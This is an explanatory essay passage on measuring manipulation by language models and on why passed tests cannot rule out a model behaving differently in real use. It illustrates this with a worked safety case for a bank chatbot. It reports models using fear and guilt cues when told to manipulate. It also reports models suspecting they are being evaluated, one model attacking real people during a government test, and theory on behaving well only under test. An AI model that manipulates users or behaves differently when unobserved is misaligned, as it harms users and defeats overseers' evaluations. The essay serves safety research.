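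The researchers also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people. They chose eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, maligning a group, casting doubt on the person's own perception, and casting doubt on their sources of information. A second language model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

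Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled its use of manipulative cues, but in the policy conversations it made no statistically significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning a group and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more. So counting cues is a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people.

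Neither measure captures manipulation itself. The first covers only eight kinds of attempted manipulation, and the second covers every kind of influence, including good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". It counts someone who chose the riskier fund because they now understood it the same as someone who chose it because the model had frightened them about inflation.

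The judge model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with lay reviewers on only 57% of a second set made up largely of borderline cases. In a small comparison, domain experts' agreement was −0.05 with the lay reviewers and 0.15 with the judge model, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So a model can learn to recognise obvious manipulation, but in borderline cases people may not share a judgement for it to learn. Penalising a system whenever such a judge objects would tend to push its behaviour towards those cases.

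The experiment gives a rough lower limit on what stronger systems can do. A model with a simple instruction could change people's minds, and some of their decisions about money, in one short conversation, and a more capable system can presumably do at least as much. The experiment does not set an upper limit, because a stronger system might use methods outside the eight cues or talk to someone for months. It also did not cover companionship or mental health, or measure how often a model would try to win people over if nobody gave it that goal. The nearest evidence comes from simulated conversations in which the model was told only to help the user decide, and still used a manipulative cue in 1.9% of its replies.

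The results do not transfer easily even between groups of people. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. Simulated users were an imperfect substitute for real people, since the model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with them.

### What a passed test leaves open

Advocates of formal methods reply that passed tests cannot rule out failures, but tests can put an upper limit on how often failures occur. If 0.1% of conversations were manipulative, the chance of finding none in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. This holds only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

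Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what happens if it doesn't. He writes a system's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of action $a$ after the conversation so far, $h$. Here $\theta$ stands for the norms that the system follows, and $z$ is anything it can observe that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as a style of prompt. Suppose that a system with norms $\theta$ never manipulates anyone, and one with norms $\theta'$ refrains only when it sees signs of a test. Then

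$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z) = \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid h, z)$$

for every conversation in the test and every signal that can occur there. Every possible set of test results is equally likely under both sets of norms, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second uses the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. All three cross safely in every test, so the tests can't reveal the second agent's incompetence or the third agent's different goal.

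The theorem assumes that two such sets of norms are possible, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that. It does not show that any existing model behaves differently outside tests, and knowledge of how developers trained a model may make one explanation much more likely than the other. A second result is more useful because it limits how large the difference can be:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

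$V$ is the largest difference in any behaviour's probability between testing and use. $I(Z;R)$ is how much information, in nats, the system's observations $Z$ give it about whether it is in testing or in use ($R$), assuming the two are equally likely.

If a system has a single clue that correctly identifies its situation 55% of the time, the information is about 0.005, so $V$ is at most 0.1. If the clue is always right, the information is about 0.69 and the formula puts no limit on $V$. Even a limit of 0.1 is weak, because a system that never manipulated anyone in tests could still do so in one real conversation in ten. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the information would have to be about five billionths.

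Current models often suspect they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure alone does not show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because it might have the same suspicion just as often in ordinary conversations. Testers would also need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

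Anthropic has partly investigated this by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, a judge connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Santos-Grueiro also thinks evidence from inside a model could distinguish systems that behave alike, but notes that nobody has yet established which internal features correspond to dependably good behaviour.

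A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a British government cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

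### A safety case for a chatbot adviser

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs with measurements, as long as it states which premises depend on proofs and which on measurements. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues published a framework for safety cases about manipulation by misaligned AI, which Akbulut and colleagues cite.

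Suppose a bank wants to offer a chatbot that helps customers choose between a safe fund and a risky one. The bank claims, with 95% confidence, that manipulation by the chatbot will move no more than £1 of savings per conversation on average.

The bank's engineers prove that the payment software never moves more than £500 as a result of one conversation. In a trial, reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no manipulation, so the rate of manipulation that they would notice is below 0.1%. Let $r$ be the share of manipulative conversations that the reviewers recognise, and let $V$ be the most by which the rate of manipulation in real use could exceed the rate in the trial. The average amount moved by manipulation is then at most

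$$£500 \times \left(\frac{0.001}{r} + V\right).$$

If the reviewers recognise half of all manipulative conversations and the chatbot behaves exactly as it did in the trial, this comes to £1.

| Premise | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The software moves at most £500 per conversation | Proved | A machine-checked proof about the payment code |
| The bank runs the software that the proof describes | Assumed | Inspections |
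| Customers act on the advice only through this software | Assumed | None; they could telephone the bank |
| Reviewers would flag fewer than 0.1% of conversations | Measured | No flags in 3,000 trial conversations |
| Reviewers recognise at least half of all manipulation | Measured for obvious cases, assumed for the rest | Planted examples |
| The chatbot and its customers are the same in use as in the trial | Assumed | Partial checks |

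The premise that real use matches the trial matters most. If $V$ is 0.1 instead of 0, the limit rises from £1 to £51. Reading more trial conversations would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the £51 comes from the possible difference between the trial and real use. If the reviewers cannot recognise the kind of manipulation the chatbot uses, the measurements provide no limit. The £500 limit still applies, because the proof does not depend on what the chatbot says.

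The bank can improve the weaker premises. To estimate $r$, it could plant manipulative conversations among those the reviewers read, though this tests only the kinds of manipulation someone has thought of. To reduce $V$, it could have the reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, chosen afterwards so that the chatbot has no way to distinguish the ones that will be reviewed. But any manipulation in the sample has already happened to a real customer. The sample also covers only conditions that have already occurred, and a chatbot that gives sound advice in a calm market might frighten customers during a crash.

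The bank could therefore begin with a proved limit of £50 per conversation. Even if $V$ were 0.1, manipulation would then move at most £5.10 on average. The bank could raise the limit as the reviewers read more real conversations, including some from a falling market.
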